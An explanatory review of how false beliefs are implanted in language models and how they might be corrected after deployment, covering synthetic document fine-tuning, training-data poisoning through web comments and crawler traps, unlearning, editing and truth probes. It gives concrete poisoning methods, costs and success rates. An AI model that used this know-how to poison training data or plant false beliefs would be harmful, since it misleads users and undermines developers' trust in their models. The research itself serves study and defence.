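# Correcting false beliefs in language models after deployment

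## How false beliefs enter a model and who can still change it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The model learns falsehoods as well as facts from this text, because the basic training procedure scores it on how well it predicts the next word, whether or not the text is true.

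An implanted belief is a false claim that a model learned in training and treats as true in its answers, reasoning or actions, whether someone planted the claim or it was an error in the data. "Belief" here refers only to how the model behaves, whether or not it has an inner life. Often nobody notices the false belief until the model is in use, and the people who notice it may be unable to change the model's weights.

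In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such beliefs to study them. One of their models learned that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). For each false fact, the team had another language model write many kinds of documents, including textbooks and news articles, that treated the claim as true. They then trained an existing assistant model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning. The team also set tasks in which the false fact mattered only incidentally, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained this way usually used their false facts in these tasks unless the fact was absurd. How well a false fact carries over to such tasks is one part of what the researchers call belief depth.

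### How a fact gets into the weights

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most text, typically between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would have made the actual next token more likely, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A page with the words "bake the cake at 450°F" therefore changes a vast number of weights slightly. Thousands of differently worded pages with the same instruction change the weights in similar ways, and these changes add up.

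Continued pretraining resumes this procedure later on new documents, for instance to add a specialist subject. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset, and developers use it mainly to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The boundary between the two is loose. For example, the cake documents resemble pretraining text but were used to train a finished assistant. A falsehood can enter the model at any of these stages.

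Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe learning as lossy compression, so the weights do not hold a copy of the text. They distinguish memorising a sentence, which lets a model reproduce it, from knowing a fact, which lets a model supply it in wording it has never seen. They trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on unseen phrasings. For a long stretch, the models had learned only general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. They learned facts about particular people later, once the network had formed an internal pathway for looking them up. In that pathway, an early layer gathers the pieces of a person's name, middle layers supply what the model associates with the name, and a late layer picks out the item that the question calls for.

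So the model has no entry reading "cake: 450°F" that an engineer could find and delete. The weights that help produce the false figure also help produce other facts, and Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about people it had learned about earlier. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, also shows a model learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining.

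A model can recognise the right answer to a question without being able to produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, which learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. The researchers then rewrote the training sentences with new answers and trained the models again. The models now gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still confirmed it, as they did the new one. A cake model trained the same way might answer "350°F" and still agree that 450°F is right. This is probably partly because the rewritten sentences never denied the old answer.

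### Which errors count as implanted beliefs

Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or harmful material in training data, and people already attempt it outside the laboratory. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds fluent but faulty text and code to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for archives and training sets. Annotators found at least one defect in 219 of 322 sampled documents. One of these documents was an ordinary-looking baseball report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

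Most falsehoods on the web are written for human readers. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires deliberately. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on the posts, and the models then repeated the story of mass arson arrests. This is an implanted belief just as much as one learned from Poison Fountain, and so is a belief learned from an honest mistake in a cookbook. The writer's intent matters a good deal for prevention, but it isn't recorded in the model's weights.

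Other wrong answers look the same to a user and have a different cause. A fact that has gone out of date was true when the model learned it. If a city elects a new mayor after training ends, the model will name the old one, and so would a model with perfectly clean data. There is no false document behind the mistake, so it falls outside the definition, although some of the same repairs apply. (A page that was already wrong when the developer collected it is an error in the data, and does count.)

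A guess has no source in the training data, so there is no document to unlearn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They show mathematically that such errors arise even when the training text contains no errors. A language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier must often fail for people the data barely mention, and the model must therefore often generate wrong dates for them. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once,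 the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will invent answers for at least a fifth of the birthday facts. Different answers across repeated attempts suggest that a model is guessing, though it can also repeat the same wrong guess.

The last kind of error comes from the sources a system draws on when it answers, not from the model's weights. Tian and Rizoiu recount that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Choosing better sources would have fixed the problem. The same pages can still implant false beliefs in a model later if a crawler collects them for the next training run.

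### From a web page to a training set

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an example of an accidental error that followed that whole route. It sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two articles from the 1950s, where faulty digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. A second accident helped it spread. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, few people remarked on it until a pseudonymous Russian chemist flagged it online in November 2022.

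Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original articles and observed how they continued. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released about four years after GPT-3, still did. The researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source based on public information about the training sets, but this remains an inference because OpenAI does not disclose its data. The test also makes the error easy to elicit, because the garbled phrase is a natural continuation of a snippet from the garbled article. The results show that the models learned the term and that later generations retained it, but they are weaker evidence that the models would explain the technique to a student as real.

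*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds that someone who doesn't own a website could deliberately get a falsehood into a model's training data by posting it in public comment areas. It broke the process into steps and measured each one.

They first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment areas on 3.4% of them. Next they replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with short planted questions and answers, and ran the software that strips a web page down to plain text. In 71.9% of cases the planted text survived. Finally they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, which leaves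 about 5.5%. Multiplying the steps gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. This is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set. Earlier research had found 250 documents enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. At 0.13%, landing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated posting. How many documents an ordinary false belief needs is a separate question.

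The estimate is probably too high at the first step, because a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a wider scan by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comment areas took posts without an account, and counting just those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. The estimate also leaves out defences against bots, since the team posted nothing on live sites, and it covers only one filtering pipeline. However, pages with planted comments passed the filters at nearly the same rate as pages with natural ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, but about 65% of planted opinions survived that too.

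Filters of this sort check form. Zhang and colleagues put Poison Fountain's output through four public pipelines, and its code passed at 93.6%, against 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Its prose passed at 0.1%, 13.0% or 50.8%, depending on the pipeline, and was rejected for its format, not its mistakes. The researchers also found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three tools built to trap or mislead crawlers, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest were computer-generated gibberish. One page of gibberish had reached FineWeb, a released training set. This route is clearly open, but there is still little direct evidence of a planted factual claim making it all the way through.

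Getting text into the training set does not guarantee an effect either. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted praise for one company over a rival. When one token in a thousand was planted, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without the planted text. Fine-tuning the largest model into an assistant shrank the gap to 2.6 percentage points, though smaller models kept more of the bias. The study tested mild preferences in models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is weak evidence about firm factual claims like the cake temperature, which Slocum and colleagues taught directly to a finished assistant.

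### Who can change what

Once someone has found the fault, they can respond in five ways. Counter-training is further training on material that states the truth. Knowledge editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights, meant to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. Unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain documents. Retrieval grounding gives the model relevant documents when a user asks a question and has it answer from them. Correction through the system prompt puts the right fact into the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation.

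The developer holds both the weights and the training data and can use all five. Deleting the bad documents and retraining from scratch would be the cleanest cure, but *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) rules this out as computationally infeasible at the scale of pretraining. Even with the data in hand, the bad documents can be hard to find. Poison Fountain generates a new text for every request, so a search for copies of a known bad document would miss the others. The developer's great advantage is that one repair reaches every user when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

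A customer of such a service has far fewer ways to correct a false belief. A bakery chain that has built a recipe assistant on somebody else's model, for example, can write "cakes bake at 350°F" into the system prompt, or keep a reliable cookbook in a document store that the assistant draws from. The false figure stays in the weights either way, so the chain has to hope that the model uses the correction whenever the temperature matters.

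Anyone can download the weights of some models, such as Llama 3.3. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines, or the models people have built from those copies, so each holder has to make the repair alone. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes someone checking such a model for backdoors. They have full access to the weights, but no training data, no trustworthy clean model for comparison, and no certainty that anything is wrong. A holder who already knows that 450°F is false is better off, because counter-training and knowledge editing need only the correct fact. Unlearning is harder because it usually requires a forget set, the documents whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set, other documents that help to preserve everything else. Without the original documents, the holder would have to write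 substitutes.

### What a repair can achieve

If the cake model no longer answers "450°F", it could be in any of several conditions, and asking it directly does not always reveal which one.

A suppressed false claim no longer appears in the model's answers but can still be recovered from the model. The cake model might avoid 450°F when a user asks for the baking temperature and still write it into the smart-oven code. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found this in small models that had learned invented facts and then gone through unlearning. The study compared them with models trained in the same way but without those facts. Some of the unlearned models looked adequate by this comparison on the phrasings used in training, but on paraphrases they still assigned the supposedly forgotten facts much higher probability than a model that had never learned them, by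 an average of 2.82 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability).

In forgetting without recovery, the false claim really is gone, but the model has not recovered the true one. The cake model now gives some arbitrary temperature or none. Rezaei and colleagues built their test around this problem. In one of their examples, false documents teach a model that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. An unlearning method may remove "United States" without restoring "South Africa", and a test that checks only for the falsehood would count that as a success.

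Restoration means that the model gives the answer it would have given had it never been misled, which for the cake model is 350°F. That answer may still be wrong, since on an obscure subject the original model might only have guessed, and a restored model would guess again. Later training on new data can also bring the falsehood back. Confirming restoration properly requires a clean reference model, trained in the same way but never on the false material, and one is seldom available outside a laboratory. Even a clean reference is somewhat imprecise. When Yang and Yeung repeated the same clean training, chance differences between runs shifted the scores of individual facts by up to 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten, so a repaired model can only be expected to score within that range.

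## What it means for a model to believe an implanted claim

A model that answers "450°F" may have absorbed the figure as thoroughly as the boiling point of water, or it may only have learned to complete one kind of sentence. The two cases probably need different repairs, and a direct question can't distinguish them. Slocum and colleagues designed their measure of belief depth to do so. They tested whether a model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it still asserts the claim when challenged, and whether the claim resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text.

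### When "belief" is the right word

The approach borrows from philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if attributing the belief is a good way to predict what the system does. It is useful to say that the cake model believes cakes should be baked at 450°F if this correctly predicts its recipes, the oven code it writes and its replies to a sceptical baker. If it predicts only the model's answer to one question, it is enough to say that the model gives that answer.

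A sceptic can object that language models have no crisp beliefs, only belief-like tendencies that diverge when the context changes. This objection is supported by a model that Slocum's team trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but when the team asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it "believes" in cubic gravity.

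The reply to this objection is that depth comes in degrees, so a mixed result is a finding about the model and doesn't invalidate the tests. Ordinary knowledge raises the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check for an implanted belief in essentially the same way as for any other. It also suggests that a belief's steadiness across contexts depends mostly on its content and little on how the model acquired it. The objection still applies to anyone who runs a single test and reports a single number. An operator has to deal with the model's behavior across contexts anyway, because one customer asks for a recipe and another for code to run an oven.

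A model can also go along with a claim it has just been given without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, therefore count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the false fact without crediting the prompt. When they put false facts in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it sometimes went along with them, but its answers almost always cited the prompt as their source.

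### How the researchers implanted claims

Slocum's team used 24 false facts, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff: events later than the model's training data | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | 5 |
| Before the cutoff: false versions of recent events | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | 5 |
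| Subtle: technical claims that sound right | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | 5 |
| Egregious: claims that contradict basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |

The cake claim counts as egregious. Its full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, so it is one of the harder claims to implant. The more probability the model gave to the false option in a two-way choice before training, the better the claim took hold afterwards. This probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

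Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes supporting details and consequences so that the documents agree with one another. For example, if gravity follows a cube law, the description should specify whether a year is still the same length. A language model then lists the kinds of document that might exist in such a world, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises each document. The 40,000 documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with the model the team mostly used.

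The team put the same short tag at the start of every document but did not train the model to predict the tag. The model learned to bring up the claim after the tag and did so less often elsewhere. The 40,000 ordinary web pages in the training data served the same purpose. Without these two measures, the model brought up the claim in answers on distantly related subjects. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, dropped both measures because they wanted the claim to be salient to their model during evaluations. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. It trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, as pretraining does.

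In experiments on the recipe, clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents made a large difference, while realism and the reputation of the people quoted made little. Variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. The team also put a notice at the top of each document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the egregious claims, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

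These experiments also partly answer how many documents it takes to implant a false belief. When a finished assistant was trained on the documents in one concentrated batch, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, fewer documents repeated more often worked about as well. The number may be very different for a claim scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

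The researchers compared document training with two quicker methods, prompting and knowledge editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts to convince the model of the claim and kept the most effective one. For knowledge editing, they used AlphaEdit, which links a subject to a new object, such as cake baking to 450°F.

### Use in related tasks

Besides setting practical jobs such as the smart-oven code, the team asked about consequences of each claim without mentioning the claim. For the cake claim, they asked about temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from a chain of guessed quantities. One was for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true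 one. In the practical jobs and in direct questioning, the team discarded answers too vague to classify.

Document-trained models also used the implanted claims when answering these less direct questions, though again not many of the egregious ones. The models gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean too, although the documents were all in English. Prompted models did about as well, so this kind of test can't show whether a model believes a claim or is following an instruction.

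AlphaEdit generalised poorly, often implanting one aspect of a claim while leaving the model's related beliefs unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit suits single associations, such as a country and its capital. Slocum's claims were whole stories, which the researchers had to split into one-sentence edits. They also tried many more rewordings of each sentence, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

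### Survival under challenge

The prompted and document-trained models behaved differently when the researchers challenged their implanted claims. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Document-trained models mostly kept to their claims, while prompted models often dropped theirs. For example, Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment by a wide margin, but the document-trained model still reported, despite the warning, that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model, whose edit had evidently failed, both said that voters had defeated it.

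The team also gave each model a text containing its implanted claim, told it that something in the text was false, and asked what it was. Document-trained models usually failed to find the falsehood unless the claim was egregious, though some did better when told that another model had written the text.

In the debates, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing against the claim. Document-trained models generally kept defending the claim with details from their training documents, while prompted models often gave in. But the opposing arguments were sometimes weak. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent mostly argued that a four-point margin was too thin to change the law so quickly, and it did not cite the actual result.

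Longer reasoning did little to dislodge the beliefs either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to think critically about its own knowledge. They asked it to reason for up to 30 steps or for a full working day, and in some runs they forced its reasoning to an exact length. None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. It switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and when the false claim was plausible, it usually switched from the true one to the false one. When reasoning about cakes, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

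Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little reason to doubt their own facts. Later models may be better at doubting them. Among open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, however, the larger ones held implanted claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

A document-trained model might conceivably be pretending to believe the claim. To check, the team told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered direct questions as convincingly as the document-trained model, but it did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The team then set up situations in which the false answer would cause someone real harm. On the subtle claims and the false recent events, the pretending model gave the false answer far less often than the document-trained model did. This is fairly good evidence that the document-trained model was not pretending,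 assuming that a model's training to avoid harm still operates while it plays a role. Training can also produce pretence instead of belief. When the team trained a model on conversations whose instructions called the claim false and told it to play along, the model did not hold the claim once they removed the instructions.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document, and then put a fact the model had never seen in the tag. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But it still abandoned the fact more often than document-trained models did when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted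 it, so a model can evidently learn to use a claim widely without learning to defend it as well.

Evidence weakened belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. When Slocum's team staged a web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts, belief in the claims fell substantially. The same account had a smaller effect in a system prompt. When the staged search instead gave an unmodified model the false account, that model adopted the falsehood about as readily as the modified model had given it up. The search result probably overrode the belief only for the length of the conversation, so the fall is weak evidence of how deeply the belief was held.

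### What the activations show

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read the statement, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted an ordinary probe on 200 statements that put things into the right or wrong category, for example by calling an airline a company or a plant, and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implanted belief as a success only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

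Claims implanted by either prompting or document training usually passed this test, except for the most egregious ones. This makes the ordinary probe a weaker measure of how deeply a model believes a claim, because prompted models had abandoned many of the same claims when challenged. The probe may be measuring what the model treats as true in the current context. The warning about false training fits this explanation, since it lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones.

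The team therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then used an adversarial probe, which is trained on both implanted and ordinary statements, labelled by whether they are actually true. They trained it on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. If some general feature of falsehood distinguishes implanted falsehoods from knowledge, such a probe should detect it.

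The probe could distinguish most of the false facts from genuine knowledge. The exceptions were all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five false events from before the cutoff.

The probe may flag a claim even if the model believes it. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often led it to state the implanted claim. A falsehood learned from a plainly written cookbook would probably leave fewer such traces, so a probe that works on beliefs implanted in experiments might miss it.

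Sutradhar and Roger read the activations differently, using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point towards. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In document-trained models, these words appeared for false facts in general but not for the fact that the model had learned. They were also largely absent when the specially trained Qwen3-8B used a fact from its tag, even though that model abandoned the fact more easily under pressure. A belief may therefore not hold even when these words are absent. The count can also miss doubt that the lens doesn't translate into one of the listed words.

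### Why depth matters for repair

Slocum's experiments show directly that a deep belief resists argument. If a bakery chain's model learned the wrong temperature from many varied documents, telling it to think carefully about baking probably won't help much, and neither will objections from customers. Giving it the correct temperature with good evidence should help more, but only while the evidence stays in the conversation.

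A shallow correction may also be held less deeply than the false belief it is meant to replace. This is an inference, because the study implanted beliefs but did not try to remove them. If a truth given in a prompt behaves like a prompted falsehood, the model will use 350°F in its recipes but abandon it when a customer pushes back. If a truth edited into the model behaves like the falsehoods implanted with AlphaEdit, the model's direct answer will change, but its oven code may not.

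A correction, however, is supported by what the model already knew, whereas the implanted claims had to overcome it. For cakes the advantage should be large, since so much ordinary text gives 350°F as the baking temperature. For a minor vote or an obscure property of concrete, the model may have learned little that supports the truth. Document training also implanted these kinds of claims most firmly, and the false recent events among them were the hardest for probes to detect, so unremarkable falsehoods may well be the most dangerous to leave in a model.

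### When continued pretraining overturns a known fact

A repair can draw on the true fact if the network still stores it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) looked inside models while training on false text overturned facts the models had already learned. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts, and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or the tiger for the fastest animal. They then continued pretraining the models only on text about these facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of the text that gave the wrong answer.

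They measured a model's preference as the difference between two log-probabilities,

$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

so a belief flips when the value drops below zero. They also classified the answers that the models actually wrote. With a tenth of the text false, models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. With half of it false, the figure was 27–33%, and at nine-tenths or more it exceeded 55%. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upwards, which the detailed results don't support.) The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the models mostly exchanged one answer for another and did not become less certain. The change tended to be abrupt. Preferences held steady for a long stretch of training and then flipped between one saved version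 of the model and the next.

These shares are fractions of the training text about one fact, not of the whole training set. Ordinary web pages about Paris would far outnumber a few planted ones, but a handful of planted pages might make up most of the training text about a small town.

To find where in the network the wrong answer overtook the right one, the researchers applied the model's final output step to each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answer scored higher mainly in layers 25 to 36. On the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" scored higher until about layer 28, after which "tiger" led by a wide margin. The pattern differed on other questions, and on one about zebras the false answer was already ahead by layer 9. The middle layers still largely scored the right answers higher when half the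 text was false, but scored the wrong ones slightly higher on average when all of it was.

The researchers then tried activation patching. While the poisoned model processed a question, they replaced its activations at one layer, at the last position of the question, with those of a clean version. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. It worked less well the more strongly the model preferred the falsehood.

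The partial reversal is only indirect evidence that the true fact can survive in the poisoned model. The replacement activations come from a model that answers correctly, so they may already contain the right answer. Patching does show that the poisoned model's remaining layers can often still turn clean activations into a correct output. The logit-lens readings are better evidence of survival, at least for questions like the one about the cheetah, because they come from the poisoned model itself. Slocum's cake model, which recalled the usual advice of 350°F before rejecting it, also suggests that the true fact can survive.

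The training also weakened the models' general abilities. An early version of one model explained fluently that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons, while later versions often gave the planted answer and then began repeating themselves. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, which Churina and colleagues attribute to the false content. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, scores fell about as much in a control run on clean data, so narrow, repetitive training may have caused most of the decline at that size. A developer who trains a model on many near-identical corrections could cause the same problem.

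Reversal remains the less developed half of this work. The version of *Layer of Truth* presented at NeurIPS in 2025 described ways of reversing the flips as still under investigation. The kind of patching used in the 2026 version requires a clean model to copy from and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged.

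## How a false belief affects reasoning beyond the direct answer

A repair that makes the cake model answer "350°F" corrects its answer to one question. Residual influence is any effect of the false belief that remains after the direct answer is right. The model may still use the false claim as a premise, such as by writing code that heats the smart oven to 450°F. Neighbouring beliefs may also have changed, so that the model recommends too hot an oven for biscuits. Or the training may have left the model generally confused about baking, so that it makes errors that fit neither the true temperature nor the false one. Searching the model's output for "450°F" would find the false premise but miss the changes in neighbouring beliefs and the general confusion.

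Most of the experiments below measured these effects before anyone tried to correct the false belief. They show how much of a model's reasoning a correction has to change, and how poorly the model's direct answer predicts the belief's other effects.

### From a fact to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu designed a game, Guess the Capital, in which a decision depends entirely on a model's answers about one fact. They first trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each target country. They gave a control version of each model the same training, but with the true capitals in place of the false ones. The training data never included the game.

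Each board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. Every card carries a code of seven binary digits, and each digit corresponds to a yes-or-no question. Question 1, for example, asks whether the capital of France is among the four cities whose code has a 1 in the first place. The model sees only the questions, not the board. To get an answer, the researchers compared how probable the model found "true" and "false" as replies, both for the four named cities $S_j$ and for the remaining four $S_j^c$:

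$$p_j = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(S_j) - \ell(S_j^c)\right]\right), \qquad \ell(S) = \log p(\text{true} \mid S) - \log p(\text{false} \mid S).$$

The answer counts as yes if $p_j$ is at least one half. Subtracting the second group cancels out any general tendency to reply "true".

A fixed rule, the decoder, then picks the card whose code matches the most of the seven answers. If cards tie, it picks the one that best fits the model's confidence in each answer. Any two codes differ in exactly four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. Because the rule is fixed, the choice can change only if the answers change.

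A false belief can lead the model to name a city that nobody planted. For example, suppose three of the eight cards have these codes, and the model gives the answers in the last row.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

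Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin. The model answers 1 and 5 as if the capital were Paris, and 2 and 6 as if it were Berlin. On the other three questions both cities require the same answer, and the model gives it. Its seven answers differ from the cards for Paris, Berlin and Rome in two places each, and from the other five cards in at least four. If the model was least confident about questions 3 and 7, the decoder breaks the tie by picking Rome. If the model also mistakenly answers no to question 3, Rome becomes the closest card, one place away, while Paris and Berlin are each three away.

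### What the direct question missed

For the direct question, the researchers gave each model five sentence openings about a country's capital and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the true city or the false one. The table shows the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card chosen, control → poisoned | True card chosen, control → poisoned |
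|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

When asked directly, all eight models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time, but the false card's share of their choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Anyone judging by the direct answers alone would have badly overestimated how often the false capital decided the game.

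The direct question's two-city format explains little of the gap, since the smallest model still preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time among eight candidates. The preference fell much more in the yes-or-no format. On a single question that separated the two cities, this model gave the answer that fit the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for the controls. The decoder reduced the effect further, because the false card can beat the true one only if it gets at least two of the four separating answers. The belief was apparently strongest in wording close to the training sentences.

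A false belief could also affect a model's choices even when its direct answer was still correct. In a version of the experiment with 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model chose the false card and its control chose the true one, and for 12 of the 18 such boards for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two controls that differed only in their random seed disagreed in this way on an average of 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

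In the smaller model, these facts had only just passed, with the true capital's lead over the false one down from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. The size of the lead didn't consistently predict which countries' decisions would change. But with only 11 countries in each, the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while its choices of the planted false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The other 16 or so points of the loss came from choosing cards that were neither the true capital nor the planted one.

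Such errors can come from a mixture of true and false premises, as in the example with Rome, or from general confusion. The questions that put both cities in the same group help to distinguish the two, since their right answer doesn't depend on which capital the model believes in. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on the separating questions fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, but accuracy on the shared ones rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%. That pattern fits a false premise. In a separate run of Gemma with fewer false statements, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 73.7% on the separating questions and from 89.3% to 70.2% on the shared ones, which looks more like confusion. (Training on the true capitals later repaired the direct answers more reliably than the game decisions.)

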